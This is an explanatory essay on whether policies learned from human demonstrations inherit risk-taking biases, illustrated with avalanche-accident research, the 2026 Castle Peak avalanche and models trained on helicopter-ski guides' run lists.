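# Do policies learned from human demonstrations inherit human risk-taking biases?

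## How machines learn from human demonstrations, and what inheriting a bias would mean

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of people using it. Engineers use it where people can show good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, as in driving, flying and handling objects with a robot arm. Language models begin their training in much the same way, by learning to predict what people wrote. The method treats what people did as the standard, even though people sometimes do dangerous things. Suppose a system learns from thousands of recorded descents by experienced skiers, some of them reckless. At the top of a slope that may avalanche, it might be as reckless as those skiers, less reckless or more reckless, or it might fail in a way that no skier ever did. The outcome depends partly on technical choices that have nothing to do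 with skiing.

### Copying by prediction

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. Behavioural cloning, the most widely used form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded situation. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s. Training then adjusts the policy to make the following sum as large as possible, taken over every recorded pair of situation and action:

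Σ log π(a|s)

The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so the sum drops sharply whenever the policy gave almost no probability to something a person did. The objective rewards only agreement with the recorded actions and has no term for safety. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call the demonstrator an expert, as is customary, but stress that the expert can be any policy, even a bad one. They also show that maximising this sum amounts to estimating the demonstrators' distribution of behaviour, including their mistakes.

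For example, 100 skiers might reach the same slope in the same conditions, with 70 skiing it and 30 turning back. If the policy gives probability q to skiing, the log-likelihood of their choices is 70 log q + 30 log(1 − q). This is about −139 at q = 0.99 and −69 at q = 0.5, and it peaks at about −61 when q = 0.7. The best possible fit therefore reproduces the skiers' mixture of choices exactly, and it would be the same if all 70 who skied had misjudged the snow in the same way.

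After fitting the mixture, engineers still have to choose how the policy turns probabilities into an action. A policy that samples actions according to their learned probabilities skis the slope 70% of the time, while one that always takes the most likely action skis it every time. If the shares are reversed, so that 30 ski and 70 turn back, the sampling policy skis 30% of the time and the other never does. Engineers can also choose behavior between these two rules with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the policy samples. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 raises 70% to about 84% under the usual formula, and a value close to zero makes the policy almost always take the most likely action.

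Suppose that skiing this slope is a bias, meaning a systematic departure from what would serve the skiers' own aims given the evidence they have. A policy that samples its actions reproduces the bias at its original strength. A policy that always takes the most likely action raises the bias from 70% to 100% when the biased skiers are in the majority, and removes it when they are in the minority. The same learning method can therefore preserve, strengthen or remove a bias, even if the skiers' psychology is the same in each case.

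The 70% average could also come from a group in which 70 of 100 people ski every slope they meet and 30 turn back from every one. A cloned policy with no memory of its earlier choices decides each time independently, so over ten such slopes it skis seven on average, as the group does. But it skis all ten only about 3% of the time, whereas 70% of the people do. It usually skis some slopes and turns back from others, which none of these people do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) address the general problem in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. Standard imitation aims to match the demonstrator's average return (the total reward collected over a task), but a person's attitude to risk shows in the whole distribution of returns. They construct a three-step task in which no policy that ignores the past comes close to the expert's distribution. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior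 using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues point out that the usual methods assume demonstrators maximise their average return and disregard history, whereas behavioural economists find that people are sensitive to risk and draw on experience.

### Which mistakes average out

Early researchers on behavioural cloning noticed that a cloned policy could be steadier than the person it copied. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged what people did at the controls of a flight simulator and used a learning program to turn the logs into an autopilot. According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, which gave about 90,000 recorded events. The program built decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, for each control in each stage of the flight, and pruned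 branches that did not improve the predictions. The pilots' logs contained many spurious movements, as well as corrections after lapses of attention, but the autopilot flew very smoothly using the pruned rules. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had found the same thing, now called the clean-up effect, in 1990.

Each of these autopilots learned from a single pilot, because pilots fly the same plan in different ways. One may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle, which is the preferred technique, and another by repeatedly pitching the nose up and down. Pruning removed what a pilot did inconsistently, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a poor technique that the pilot used on all 30 flights.

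Pooling demonstrations from many people can also remove errors that each person makes habitually, if different people make different errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in chess games from the public server Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to a certain ceiling, then rated the model in matches against a chess engine. At a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

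Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, training alone cannot lift a model above its best demonstrator. A model that samples from a perfect fit plays the average of its players' move distributions, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. If weak players all find the sound move fairly often but make different blunders, the sound move gets the most votes. The gain was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because stronger players' moves vary less. Their measurements of move variety are consistent with this, but cover only common positions, mostly from the opening and the endgame.

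All this depends on the demonstrators making independent errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built that condition into a later experiment with fictional facts and simulated experts. A language model that learned from 100 experts, each correct on 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities (temperature 1), its accuracy stayed near the experts' own. But Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

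Even moderately correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting among repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the standard formula, by which N votes whose errors have an average correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at the same correlation ten thousand skiers would count as little more than three. Votes among different language models have a similar problem. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

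If one skier misreads a map, a policy that follows the majority won't copy the mistake. But if most of the skiers trust a slope because it already has tracks on it, the policy will make that mistake every time.

A learner trained on many people's demonstrations can also outperform the individual demonstrators through what Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. People may produce more of the data in the areas where they are competent, as lawyers comment more often on law. On dangerous slopes, the opposite could well happen. Cautious skiers seldom ski such slopes, so they contribute few recorded descents. If the recordings also omit the times when somebody turned back, reckless skiers supply most of the examples. The learner would then imitate a mix of skiers more reckless than the population they came from.

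### Inferring the goal instead of copying the act

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a different route. It infers from behaviour the reward a person seems to pursue, and then plans for that reward, which promises sensible action on mountains that nobody has recorded. To get from behaviour back to reward, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain that existing methods typically take the demonstrator to be either optimal or noisily rational. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, with random errors that become rarer as the difference in value grows:

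P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the field's default model of random choice and derives it from a few axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on which other actions are available.

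If 70 skiers ski the slope and 30 turn back, the formula gives exp(β × difference) = 7/3, so the inferred value of skiing is about 0.85/β higher than that of turning back. A planner that maximises this reward skis every time. The model handles random slips well because it assumes they occur, but it treats an error that most skiers share as a preference, and the error becomes part of the inferred reward. The result also depends on the assumed β, since a learner that assumes people choose very consistently draws strong conclusions from every choice. In the simulated grid worlds of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it appeared safer to rate the demonstrator's consistency slightly too low than too high. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each judgement, so that less reliable judgements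 have less influence. Bounded-rationality models go further by representing the systematic errors themselves.

### When the copy leaves the recorded path

A policy in use moves beyond the recorded situations because its own actions decide where it goes next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift. A skiing robot that turns slightly wide may arrive on a steep roll that every demonstrator avoided. With no example to follow there, it is more likely to choose a wrong action and go further off course. Bain and Sammut had seen this problem in their simulator, where a clone could fail entirely outside the range of its training data. A policy that predicts recorded actions well may therefore still fail in use, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also warns.

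Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that demonstrators encounter. If it stayed in those situations, it would make about Tε mistakes over T steps. But a first mistake can lead to mistakes on every later step, up to T of them, so the expected number can reach the order of T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the policy would make about 0.1 mistakes if it stayed in those situations, but could make as many as ten if it did not.

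Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover soon after a wrong step, which is not the case in an avalanche. DAgger also does not correct a shared bias, because the new answers come from the same people.

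Later work has found that errors compound less in some settings and much more in others. Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations a learner needs can be independent of the length of the task. Their cleanest result assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, a total reward with a fixed range, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. For a smooth policy without randomness, the error in use can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this problem.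 In the paper's simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time also avoided it.

In the robot experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors played a significant part only with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations. The choice between skiing and turning back is therefore easier to copy faithfully than the steering on the way down, where having few recordings does the most harm. A crash caused by compounding steering errors doesn't reproduce anything the demonstrators did, but an observer who saw only the crash could easily blame them for it.

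### Four causes of one recorded choice

Even if a policy copies a person's behavior perfectly, we still don't know why the person behaved that way. If a recording shows a skier dropping into a dangerous slope, the skier may have known the danger and accepted it, underestimated it, made a one-off mistake, or had good reason to believe the snow was safe that day.

Knowing acceptance depends on risk attitude, which is how much danger a person accepts for a given gain when they judge the danger correctly. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate it with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, and both put their chance of getting a table there at about 50%. Nate tries the popular restaurant, and Kate goes to the mediocre one, which is sure to have room. They differ only in how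 they weigh a possible loss against a possible gain. A taste for danger in this sense is not a bias, since a skier who sees the odds clearly may be pursuing exactly what he wants. It can still be unwelcome in a machine, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that systems calibrated to reckless users may themselves be reckless. A policy has inherited the taste if, with the correct odds among its inputs, it accepts the same danger for the same gain as the skiers did, and turns back at the same point as they do when the odds worsen or the gain shrinks. Lazzati and Metelli's criterion is stricter and requires the policy to reproduce the skiers' whole distribution of good and bad outcomes.

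A skier of ordinary caution can choose the same descent because of a mistaken belief. Shah and colleagues simulate an overconfident agent in a grid world where moves sometimes go astray. The agent overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result, so it takes the shortest path to its goal, right beside squares that carry a heavy penalty. It gives the penalty normal weight but underestimates the chance of slipping onto those squares. Such an error can be recognised by how choices vary across situations. Skiers who wrongly take old tracks as a sign of safety will ski tracked slopes more readily than untracked ones of equal danger, while an appetite for risk should show on both. A policy that reproduces this difference has inherited the misjudgement, at least in its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the network counts as a belief. In practice, mistaken beliefs and attitudes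 to risk are hard to distinguish. Clatterbuck and colleagues remark that when people treat small and large probabilities differently, it can be difficult to say whether they are weighting risk or getting the probabilities wrong.

Random error is the easiest to recognise, because a skier who makes one would usually choose differently in the same conditions. A policy that samples its actions has inherited random error if it errs about as often as the people did. These errors should largely disappear when the policy instead takes its most likely action, so any that remain were probably not random.

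The remaining possibility is hidden information, which the demonstrator knew and acted on but the learner's inputs do not contain. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a learner with fewer inputs than its teacher ends up with the average of the teacher's choices over everything the learner cannot observe. Their example has four doors. The first opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. A teacher who knows which door gives 2 always opens it. A learner that copies this teacher without that knowledge picks among the three doors at random and gets an average reward of −2/3, although it could have got 1 by working out the code.

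Suppose a ski guide tests the snowpack each morning, finds it stable on 70% of days, and skis only on those days. If the recordings omit the test result and nothing else in them reveals it, a policy that samples actions at the rates the guide took them will ski on 70% of days regardless of the snow, and so will ski on unstable snow on 21% of all days. A policy that always takes the most likely action will ski every day, including the 30% when the snow is unstable. Both policies take a risk the guide never took, so they did not inherit it from the guide. Adding the test result to the recordings and retraining would show whether its absence was the cause. If it was the only cause, the new policy should stay off the slope on the same days as the guide.

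## Why skilled people take fatal risks in avalanche terrain

Investigators of avalanche accidents can usually establish what the victims did, but seldom why. McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, describes the death of his friend Steve, who triggered an avalanche with two companions while crossing a treed slope on a day of high danger. Some people blamed recklessness, but McCammon did not, because Steve had told him weeks earlier that his reckless days were over and that he now skied to enjoy the outdoors and come home to his wife and small daughter. Steve had avalanche training, had visited the area within the previous week, and took a popular route. McCammon attributed the accident to Steve's mistaken belief that this route was safe.

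McCammon attributed such risk-taking to heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use in daily life, mostly without noticing. These rules work well for crossing a road or avoiding embarrassment, but he thinks several of them give people a grossly wrong impression of the hazard in avalanche terrain. He calls these heuristic traps. Many skiers would share such an error, so pooling their demonstrations would not average it out.

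### Six rules of thumb and 715 accidents

In *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, McCammon (2002) looked for four such rules in records of 598 US accidents. The 2004 study extended the work to six rules and 715 recreational accidents between 1972 and 2003. The records came from the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, published accident histories, forecasters' annual reports, websites and newspapers.

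McCammon computed an exposure score for each accident from seven signs of danger. He chose signs that victims, witnesses and rescuers would all have noticed, so that the score depended less on who wrote the report. An obvious avalanche path was present in 82% of the accidents, and 66% followed recent loading of the slope by wind or by more than 15 cm of snow. Terrain that would make a slide worse, such as a cliff or gully, was present in 58%, and a posted danger rating of "considerable" or higher in 55%. Other recent avalanches nearby (35%), thaw or rain (20%), and direct signs of unstable snow, such as cracking (17%), were less common. These shares add up to an average of 3.3 signs per accident. Almost three quarters of the accidents had at least three signs, and McCammon could not establish for any accident that all seven were absent.

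Ignorance does not explain this. Of the 484 parties whose training McCammon could determine, 43% included someone with formal avalanche training, and another 24% knew about the hazard in a general way. The trained parties did not have significantly lower exposure scores than the untrained ones.

He then tested whether parties had passed more danger signs when the cue for each heuristic was present. The overall difference was statistically significant for all six heuristics.

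| Heuristic | The rule of thumb | Accident parties compared | More danger signs among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Behave as before in a place one knows | 211 in familiar terrain, 56 in unfamiliar | Parties in familiar terrain |
| Consistency | Stick to an earlier decision | 253 strongly committed to a goal, 138 not | Committed parties |
| Acceptance | Do what wins the notice or respect of others | 109 of men and women, 371 all male | Mixed parties |
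| Expert halo | Credit an impressive leader with avalanche skill | 133 with a clear leader, 465 with none or unclear | Parties with a leader |
| Social facilitation | In company, take more risk if confident and less if not | 211 that had met other people, 97 that had not | Parties that had met others |
| Scarcity | Prize what someone else may take first | 31 bound for untracked snow, 180 for tracked, all after meeting others | Parties bound for untracked snow |

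The cues associated with greater exposure to danger differed by level of training. Parties without avalanche skills passed more danger signs with an equally unskilled leader than with no leader. Parties with advanced training seemed to rely on familiar terrain and the presence of other people. When those cues were present, they exposed themselves to three or four more danger signs on average, and in familiar terrain they did about as badly as parties with little or no training. The correlation between the number of cues and the exposure score was 0.29 for untrained parties and 0.56 for those with advanced training. McCammon notes that well-documented accidents tend to have more cues and more danger signs on record, which would produce some correlation by itself.

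After meeting others, trained parties passed more danger signs, while parties without formal training passed somewhat fewer. This result for social facilitation is the hardest to explain by record-keeping, because fuller reporting would push both groups' scores in the same direction. Psychologists have found the same split in other settings, where an audience makes confident people bolder and unsure people more careful.

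Other results have simpler explanations. Untracked snow is most common just after a storm, and recent snowfall is one of the seven signs, so parties heading for untracked slopes could score higher because of the weather alone. McCammon did find that posted danger ratings were higher when the scarcity cue was present. He looked for a similar difference behind the consistency result and found none. For acceptance, he suggests that men took more risks to impress the women in their party, but accident records don't include motives.

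All the parties in the study had an accident, and McCammon stresses that such data can show only correlations. For example, 79% of the accidents with a known setting happened in familiar terrain, but if 90% of all tours go there, its accident rate is less than half that of unfamiliar terrain. Comparing the danger signs that victims faced in each setting doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose equal numbers of parties visit familiar and unfamiliar slopes, half on moderately dangerous days and half on very dangerous ones. On the unfamiliar slopes, two parties have accidents on the moderately dangerous days and four on the very dangerous days. On the familiar slopes, local knowledge prevents only one of these accidents, on a moderately dangerous day. The share of accidents on very dangerous days is then 67% in unfamiliar terrain and 80% in familiar terrain, although people took the same chances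 in both. To rule this out, researchers would need records of tours that ended without an accident.

### Skiing for status

Some skiers may see the danger clearly and go anyway because of what other people will think. In early 2018, Andrea Mannberg, Jordy Hendrikx and Jerry Johnson surveyed North American backcountry skiers and snowboarders online to find out who has positional preferences, meaning that their satisfaction depends on how they compare with others, and whether those people accept more avalanche risk.

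Respondents to the survey imagined a weekend of good snow on terrain they had judged safe. They then said how they would feel on learning that friends had ridden much more challenging terrain, or much less challenging terrain. They counted as positional only if they would be less satisfied with their own weekend in the first case and more satisfied in the second. About a third met both conditions.

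Respondents also read about a ski tour with a choice of two runs. The Field was a gentle slope where an avalanche was unlikely. The Bowl was steep, and avalanches could slide into it from several sides. The weather, snow and general danger level were the same for both. Respondents said which run they would prefer, and which they would accept if someone in the group wanted to ski it and nobody else objected.

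Mannberg, Hendrikx and Johnson published two analyses of this survey, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *Keeping Up with Jeremy Jones*, a 2018 conference paper, gives a sample of 796 in its abstract but uses 745 people in its main regressions. It estimates that 23% of positional people would accept the Bowl, against 15% of the others. *Risky positioning* (2021, first published online in 2020) uses the 648 people who answered every relevant question. In this sample, being positional raised the probability of accepting the Bowl by nine percentage points, or nearly 45% in relative terms. A tendency to talk or post more about the steep run than the gentle one had a similar effect.

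Both analyses control for how risky people thought the Bowl was and their stated willingness to take risks, so the difference is unlikely to come from positional people just underestimating the danger. Perceived risk still mattered more, with each extra point on a seven-point scale lowering acceptance by 18.5 percentage points.

Avalanche training helped, but it didn't remove the influence of status. People with professional training were about 20 percentage points less likely to accept the Bowl than people with none. But within each level of training, positional people were still more willing to accept it than the rest, and Mannberg and colleagues found no significant evidence that training narrowed the gap. With only 96 untrained and 128 professionally trained respondents in the later analysis, they could have missed a moderate difference. Professionally trained people were also more likely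 to be positional.

Only 7% of respondents preferred the Bowl, while about a quarter would accept it. Of those who would accept it in the 2018 analysis, 69% rated it riskier than the Field, and the rest thought the two equally risky. Mannberg and colleagues also found that positional people were more likely to accept a run they judged riskier than their favourite. These people know they are taking extra risk, whether or not doing so for status is a mistake. A GPS track of the descent would look the same whether a skier preferred the Bowl or only accepted it.

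At the 2018 rates, a policy that imitated the whole sample by choosing each action as often as respondents did would accept the Bowl about 18% of the time. If nobody were positional, it would do so 15% of the time, so status accounts for less than three percentage points. A policy that always took the most likely action would never accept the Bowl. However, training data built from tracks that people share online might represent a different population. Respondents were more likely to post pictures of the steep run than of the gentle one, and those who favoured the steep run in what they posted or told friends had a 43% chance of being positional, against 26% for the others. Shared tracks would therefore probably over-represent steep descents and people who ski them for an audience.

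All these choices were hypothetical, and since many respondents came to the survey through avalanche centres and course providers, some may have given the answer they thought was correct. The evidence on real accidents is thin. Positional people were over-represented among those who had been in an avalanche accident with injuries, but only 29 respondents had been in one. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065. There was no significant difference for close calls.

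### Why experience corrects so little

Experience ought to correct a skier who misjudges avalanche danger, but accidents are too rare to teach much. Suppose a skier wonders whether her habits carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident per tour or a 1 in 10,000 risk. She has completed 200 tours without an accident. The probability of such a record is

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.980 at the lower risk, and

(1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819 at the higher.

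Her 200 tours without an accident are only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. If she thought both equally likely at the start, she should now give the lower risk a probability of 54%. At 21 days a season, the average in the survey by Mannberg and colleagues, 200 tours take more than nine winters. She would need about 3,300 tours without an accident, or more than 150 winters, before the evidence favoured the lower risk by 20 to 1. A single accident would favour the higher risk by 10 to 1, but she might not survive it.

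Someone who thinks nine winters of safe returns have proved her judgement is therefore overconfident, even if her judgement is good. The same problem affects anyone who picks demonstrators by their record, because out of 1,000 skiers with the riskier habits, 819 would also finish 200 tours without an accident.

Feedback in avalanche terrain is also one-sided. A skier who crosses a dangerous slope safely gets a good run and no sign of how close the slope came to sliding. If she turns back, she loses the run and rarely finds out whether she was right. Most of her direct experience therefore encourages her to cross such slopes.

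Close calls happen much more often than injuries, and about 41% of the respondents had been in a close call or an accident. In the 2018 analysis, these people were no less willing than the others to accept the Bowl. They may have been bolder to begin with, so their experience could have made them more careful than they had been, but still no more cautious than the others. The total number of days people had spent in the backcountry also did not predict their answer in the later analysis.

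McCammon argues that beginners depend on other people, and that as they progress to experts they become overconfident about familiar terrain and their ability to manage the hazard. He inferred this from the conditions in which trained parties had accidents, and did not measure anyone's confidence. The survey by Mannberg and colleagues does not establish whether experts are overconfident either. In the later analysis, 43% of respondents called themselves expert or extreme backcountry travellers, while only 20% had professional avalanche training, but the self-rating mostly concerned skiing ability and nobody tested it.

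To measure skiers' calibration directly, researchers would ask them how likely each slope is to avalanche, then check how often slopes with the same estimate do. A well-calibrated skier's estimates would match those frequencies. But checking estimates of around 1 in 1,000 would require following many thousands of descents, and the data would still omit the slopes that people avoided. Testing skiers' snow knowledge or comparing their route choices with expert opinion would be more practical, but these tests would measure confidence in those skills, which may differ from confidence about surviving.

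### Whether heuristic traps explain anything

McCammon's six traps became a standard part of avalanche education, but Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* that the traps, as courses present them, are so loosely defined that it is unclear what they describe. They judge the traps to be of "negligible value" to teaching meant to be based on the best available information. They credit McCammon with drawing attention to how people decide, but say the avalanche community overlooked limits that his original work had stated clearly.

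McCammon counts at least four cues in Steve's accident, because the group had a goal, knew the terrain, regarded Steve as the most knowledgeable and met another party on the way. Most uneventful ski tours would show the same four. An instructor learns little from finding these cues after an accident unless they are rarer on tours that end well.

A defender can answer that McCammon's definitions were concrete enough for cases to be counted. For example, anyone with suitable records could check whether each party had met other people and repeat the comparison. He also found that meeting other people was associated with more danger signs for trained parties and fewer for untrained ones, which can be tested. The terms became vague when courses used them to label whatever had gone wrong.

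The two sides disagree less about teaching than it might seem. McCammon himself expected courses on human psychology alone to do little to reduce accidents, because trained victims had ignored danger signs they knew well. He wanted simple decision tools that are quick enough to compete with the heuristics. Helicopter-ski guides use such a tool when they agree each morning on a list of open and closed runs. The tool's effectiveness does not depend on whether familiarity or status led people onto the slope. The difference matters more for a learner that copies their decisions, because a false belief and a wish to impress lead to different behaviour once the group or the conditions change.

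### The Castle Peak avalanche

On 17 February 2026 an avalanche near Castle Peak, in California's Sierra Nevada, killed three guides from Blackbird Mountain Guides and six of their clients. Four guides were leading 11 clients back to the road after a three-day stay at the Frog Lake huts. According to the company's *Statements and Reports* (2026), all four guides had professional training or certification in backcountry skiing, and all were avalanche instructors.

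The Sierra Avalanche Center had published a warning at 5 a.m. and rated the danger high, the second-highest level on the scale. SnowBrains' *10 Skiers Still Missing After Huge Avalanche on Castle Peak, CA* reports that the center's forecasters advised against travel in, near or below avalanche terrain and said that large avalanches might run through trees. They told anyone who went out on gentler ground to make sure no steeper slope connected to it from above or from the side.

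The centre's April report on the accident, quoted in SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9*, describes a party that passed through the runout zone of an avalanche path, the area where sliding snow comes to rest, when avalanches were likely to very likely. A guide and a client had fallen behind with a broken ski binding, and the avalanche buried the other 13 people. Rescuers found eight of the dead within an area 20 feet square. The investigators commented that accepted practice is to expose one person at a time to avalanche terrain, and that groups of four or more have a higher chance of being caught. In McCammon's records, by contrast, parties of more than ten had some of the lowest exposure scores, but those records cover only accidents, so they cannot show how likely a group is to have one.

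The centre's investigators did not claim to know why the party was there. Their account relied heavily on two survivors who had been near the back and had not helped plan the route. Baron reports in *Report finds group hit by deadly Sierra avalanche skirted basic safety practice* that the investigators left many questions about decisions and travel plans open.

Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional with 35 years' experience, had more evidence. Blackbird commissioned him in April and released his preliminary report on 9 August. He used weather data, guides' records, GPS tracks and interviews. In the passages the company quotes, he places the group in trees on a broad valley floor with a slope of only 10 to 11 degrees. From one guide's GPS track, he concludes that the group appear to have tried two or three times to cross to the far side of a creek, which was farther from the avalanche runout,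 and that open water and vertical banks most likely stopped them.

Sharaf, quoted in The Inertia, said the most likely reason for the lack of spacing was that "the guides did not recognize that they were in an avalanche path". The trees stood close together, more trees covered the slope between the group and where the avalanche started, and the ground looked like what they had just crossed. A blizzard can also make it impossible to navigate with a phone map. There was another route, but it crossed private land whose owners had aggressively pursued trespassers.

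The two reports agree on much of what happened, including that nobody knows whether the group triggered the avalanche, but they help to explain different decisions. Sharaf's explanation covers the minutes below the slope, when the guides let the group bunch up, but not the decision to leave the huts in a storm on a day of high danger. If the guides judged that the trip out was worth the risk, they accepted a known danger and then misjudged where it lay. The forecasters had warned that a party on gentle ground could fail to notice a steep slope above.

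There is some evidence that the guides misjudged the hazard. SierraDescents' *thoughts on perry peak* (2026), a blog post that relays interviews in the New York Times, says the guides made clients spread out on some of the avalanche terrain they crossed earlier that day. When the group later bunched up, the guides probably had not recognised the danger, rather than being incautious. But the blogger also suggests that the storm had left the guides distracted, which could explain the same behaviour. Blackbird paid for the report and had an interest in its outcome, though the GPS track is evidence regardless of who commissioned the analysis.

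California's workplace safety agency took a harsher view, and in August it fined the company $151,300. KUNR's *Cal/OSHA fines Blackbird Mountain Guides more than $150,000 over deadly avalanche* (2026) summarises the agency's finding as a wilful failure to pull the guides out of avalanche terrain under high danger. The Inertia also lists a fine for "failing to adequately identify and assess avalanche hazards". So the agency faulted the company both for leaving its guides exposed to a known danger and for assessing the danger badly. Blackbird has appealed.

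McCammon's traps fit the accident easily, which is a weakness. The party had a destination and a reason to reach it, which would count as consistency. It had expert leaders, and one client told the New York Times that he had kept quiet because he was not an expert, according to a summary in San Francisco Download (2026). His account resembles the expert halo, except that the halo means crediting leaders with skills they lack, and these leaders were qualified. In McCammon's data, parties with trained leaders did no worse than trained parties that decided together. Two guided groups had merged that morning, so social facilitation could have played a part. Scarcity fits least, because the group was trying to get home. Nothing published about the accident shows that any of these cues changed a decision.

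If the slope had held for another half hour, the same decisions would have led to a hard but successful trip, and the guide's GPS track would have been one more demonstration by a qualified professional. The track shows the party turning towards the far side of the valley two or three times, coming back each time, and then continuing below a loaded slope. A policy trained on such tracks without data on the state of the creek would learn to continue below the slope, but could not learn that the guides had been trying to get away from it.

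## A model trained on the decisions of helicopter-ski guides

Every morning, before anyone leaves the lodge, helicopter-ski guides in Canada go through a list of named ski runs and mark each one open or closed for the day. Over several winters, these lists become a large set of demonstrations by professionals in avalanche terrain. In *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding*, Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues (2025) used such lists to train models that predict whether guides will open or close a run. Each model is a policy in which the situation is a run on a particular morning and the action is marking it open or closed. The researchers want the models to support guides' discussions and help train new guides, and do not propose that the models open runs by themselves.

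### The morning run list

The run list is an early step in choosing where to ski. *Exploring the relationship between avalanche hazard and run list terrain choices* (Sterchi, Haegeli and Mair, 2019) describes the process at Northern Escape Heli Skiing in British Columbia as a series of filters. The guides first assess the avalanche hazard across the whole area and then agree on the run list. During the day, a lead guide picks from the open runs, and each guide chooses a line down the run for their own group.

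This procedure may reduce bias before anyone records a decision. The guides decide together in a meeting, with no guests waiting above a slope of fresh snow, and Sykes and colleagues write that this limits emotional and time pressure. At Northern Escape, a run opens only if every guide agrees that it has at least one line fit for guests. If five guides each wrongly accepted a dangerous run 20% of the time, independently of one another, all five would accept it about once in 3,000 mornings. But the guides rely on the same snow observations and may defer to a senior colleague, so the protection must be weaker. Neither study compared guides' decisions with and without a list, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

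A policy trained on the guides' GPS tracks would also copy choices made later in the day, when guests are watching and time is short. The morning codes don't include those choices, so a policy trained on the codes avoids one source of bias, but it also learns nothing about picking a safe line once the group is on the mountain.

The meeting is fairly hurried. Canadian Mountain Holidays Galena, the lodge that Sykes and colleagues studied, has 295 runs. Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues (2024), in *Response to reviewer comments*, give their local guide's rough estimate that the meeting lasts 15 minutes, or about three seconds per run, so the guides can't discuss most of them. They code open runs green, closed runs red, and runs they did not consider black. They might not consider a run because it has too little snow, is too far away in that day's weather, or is obviously too dangerous.

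Even so, the codes reflect real skill. Sterchi and colleagues analysed about 26,000 of them from Northern Escape and found that the guides' response to danger depended on the terrain. When the hazard rating rose from low to considerable, the odds of a run being open fell to about a fifth of their previous value for a group of runs mostly at or below the treeline, and to less than a hundredth for steep alpine runs. A model that copied this pattern would inherit the guides' good judgement along with any bias.

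### From codes to a policy

Sykes and colleagues used records from seven winters between 2015/16 and 2022/23, leaving out 2020/21 because of the pandemic. They kept the 192 runs that lay fully inside the lodge's area, had at least ten GPS tracks and had information from a survey of the guides. These criteria exclude runs that guides seldom ski, possibly including some they consistently avoid.

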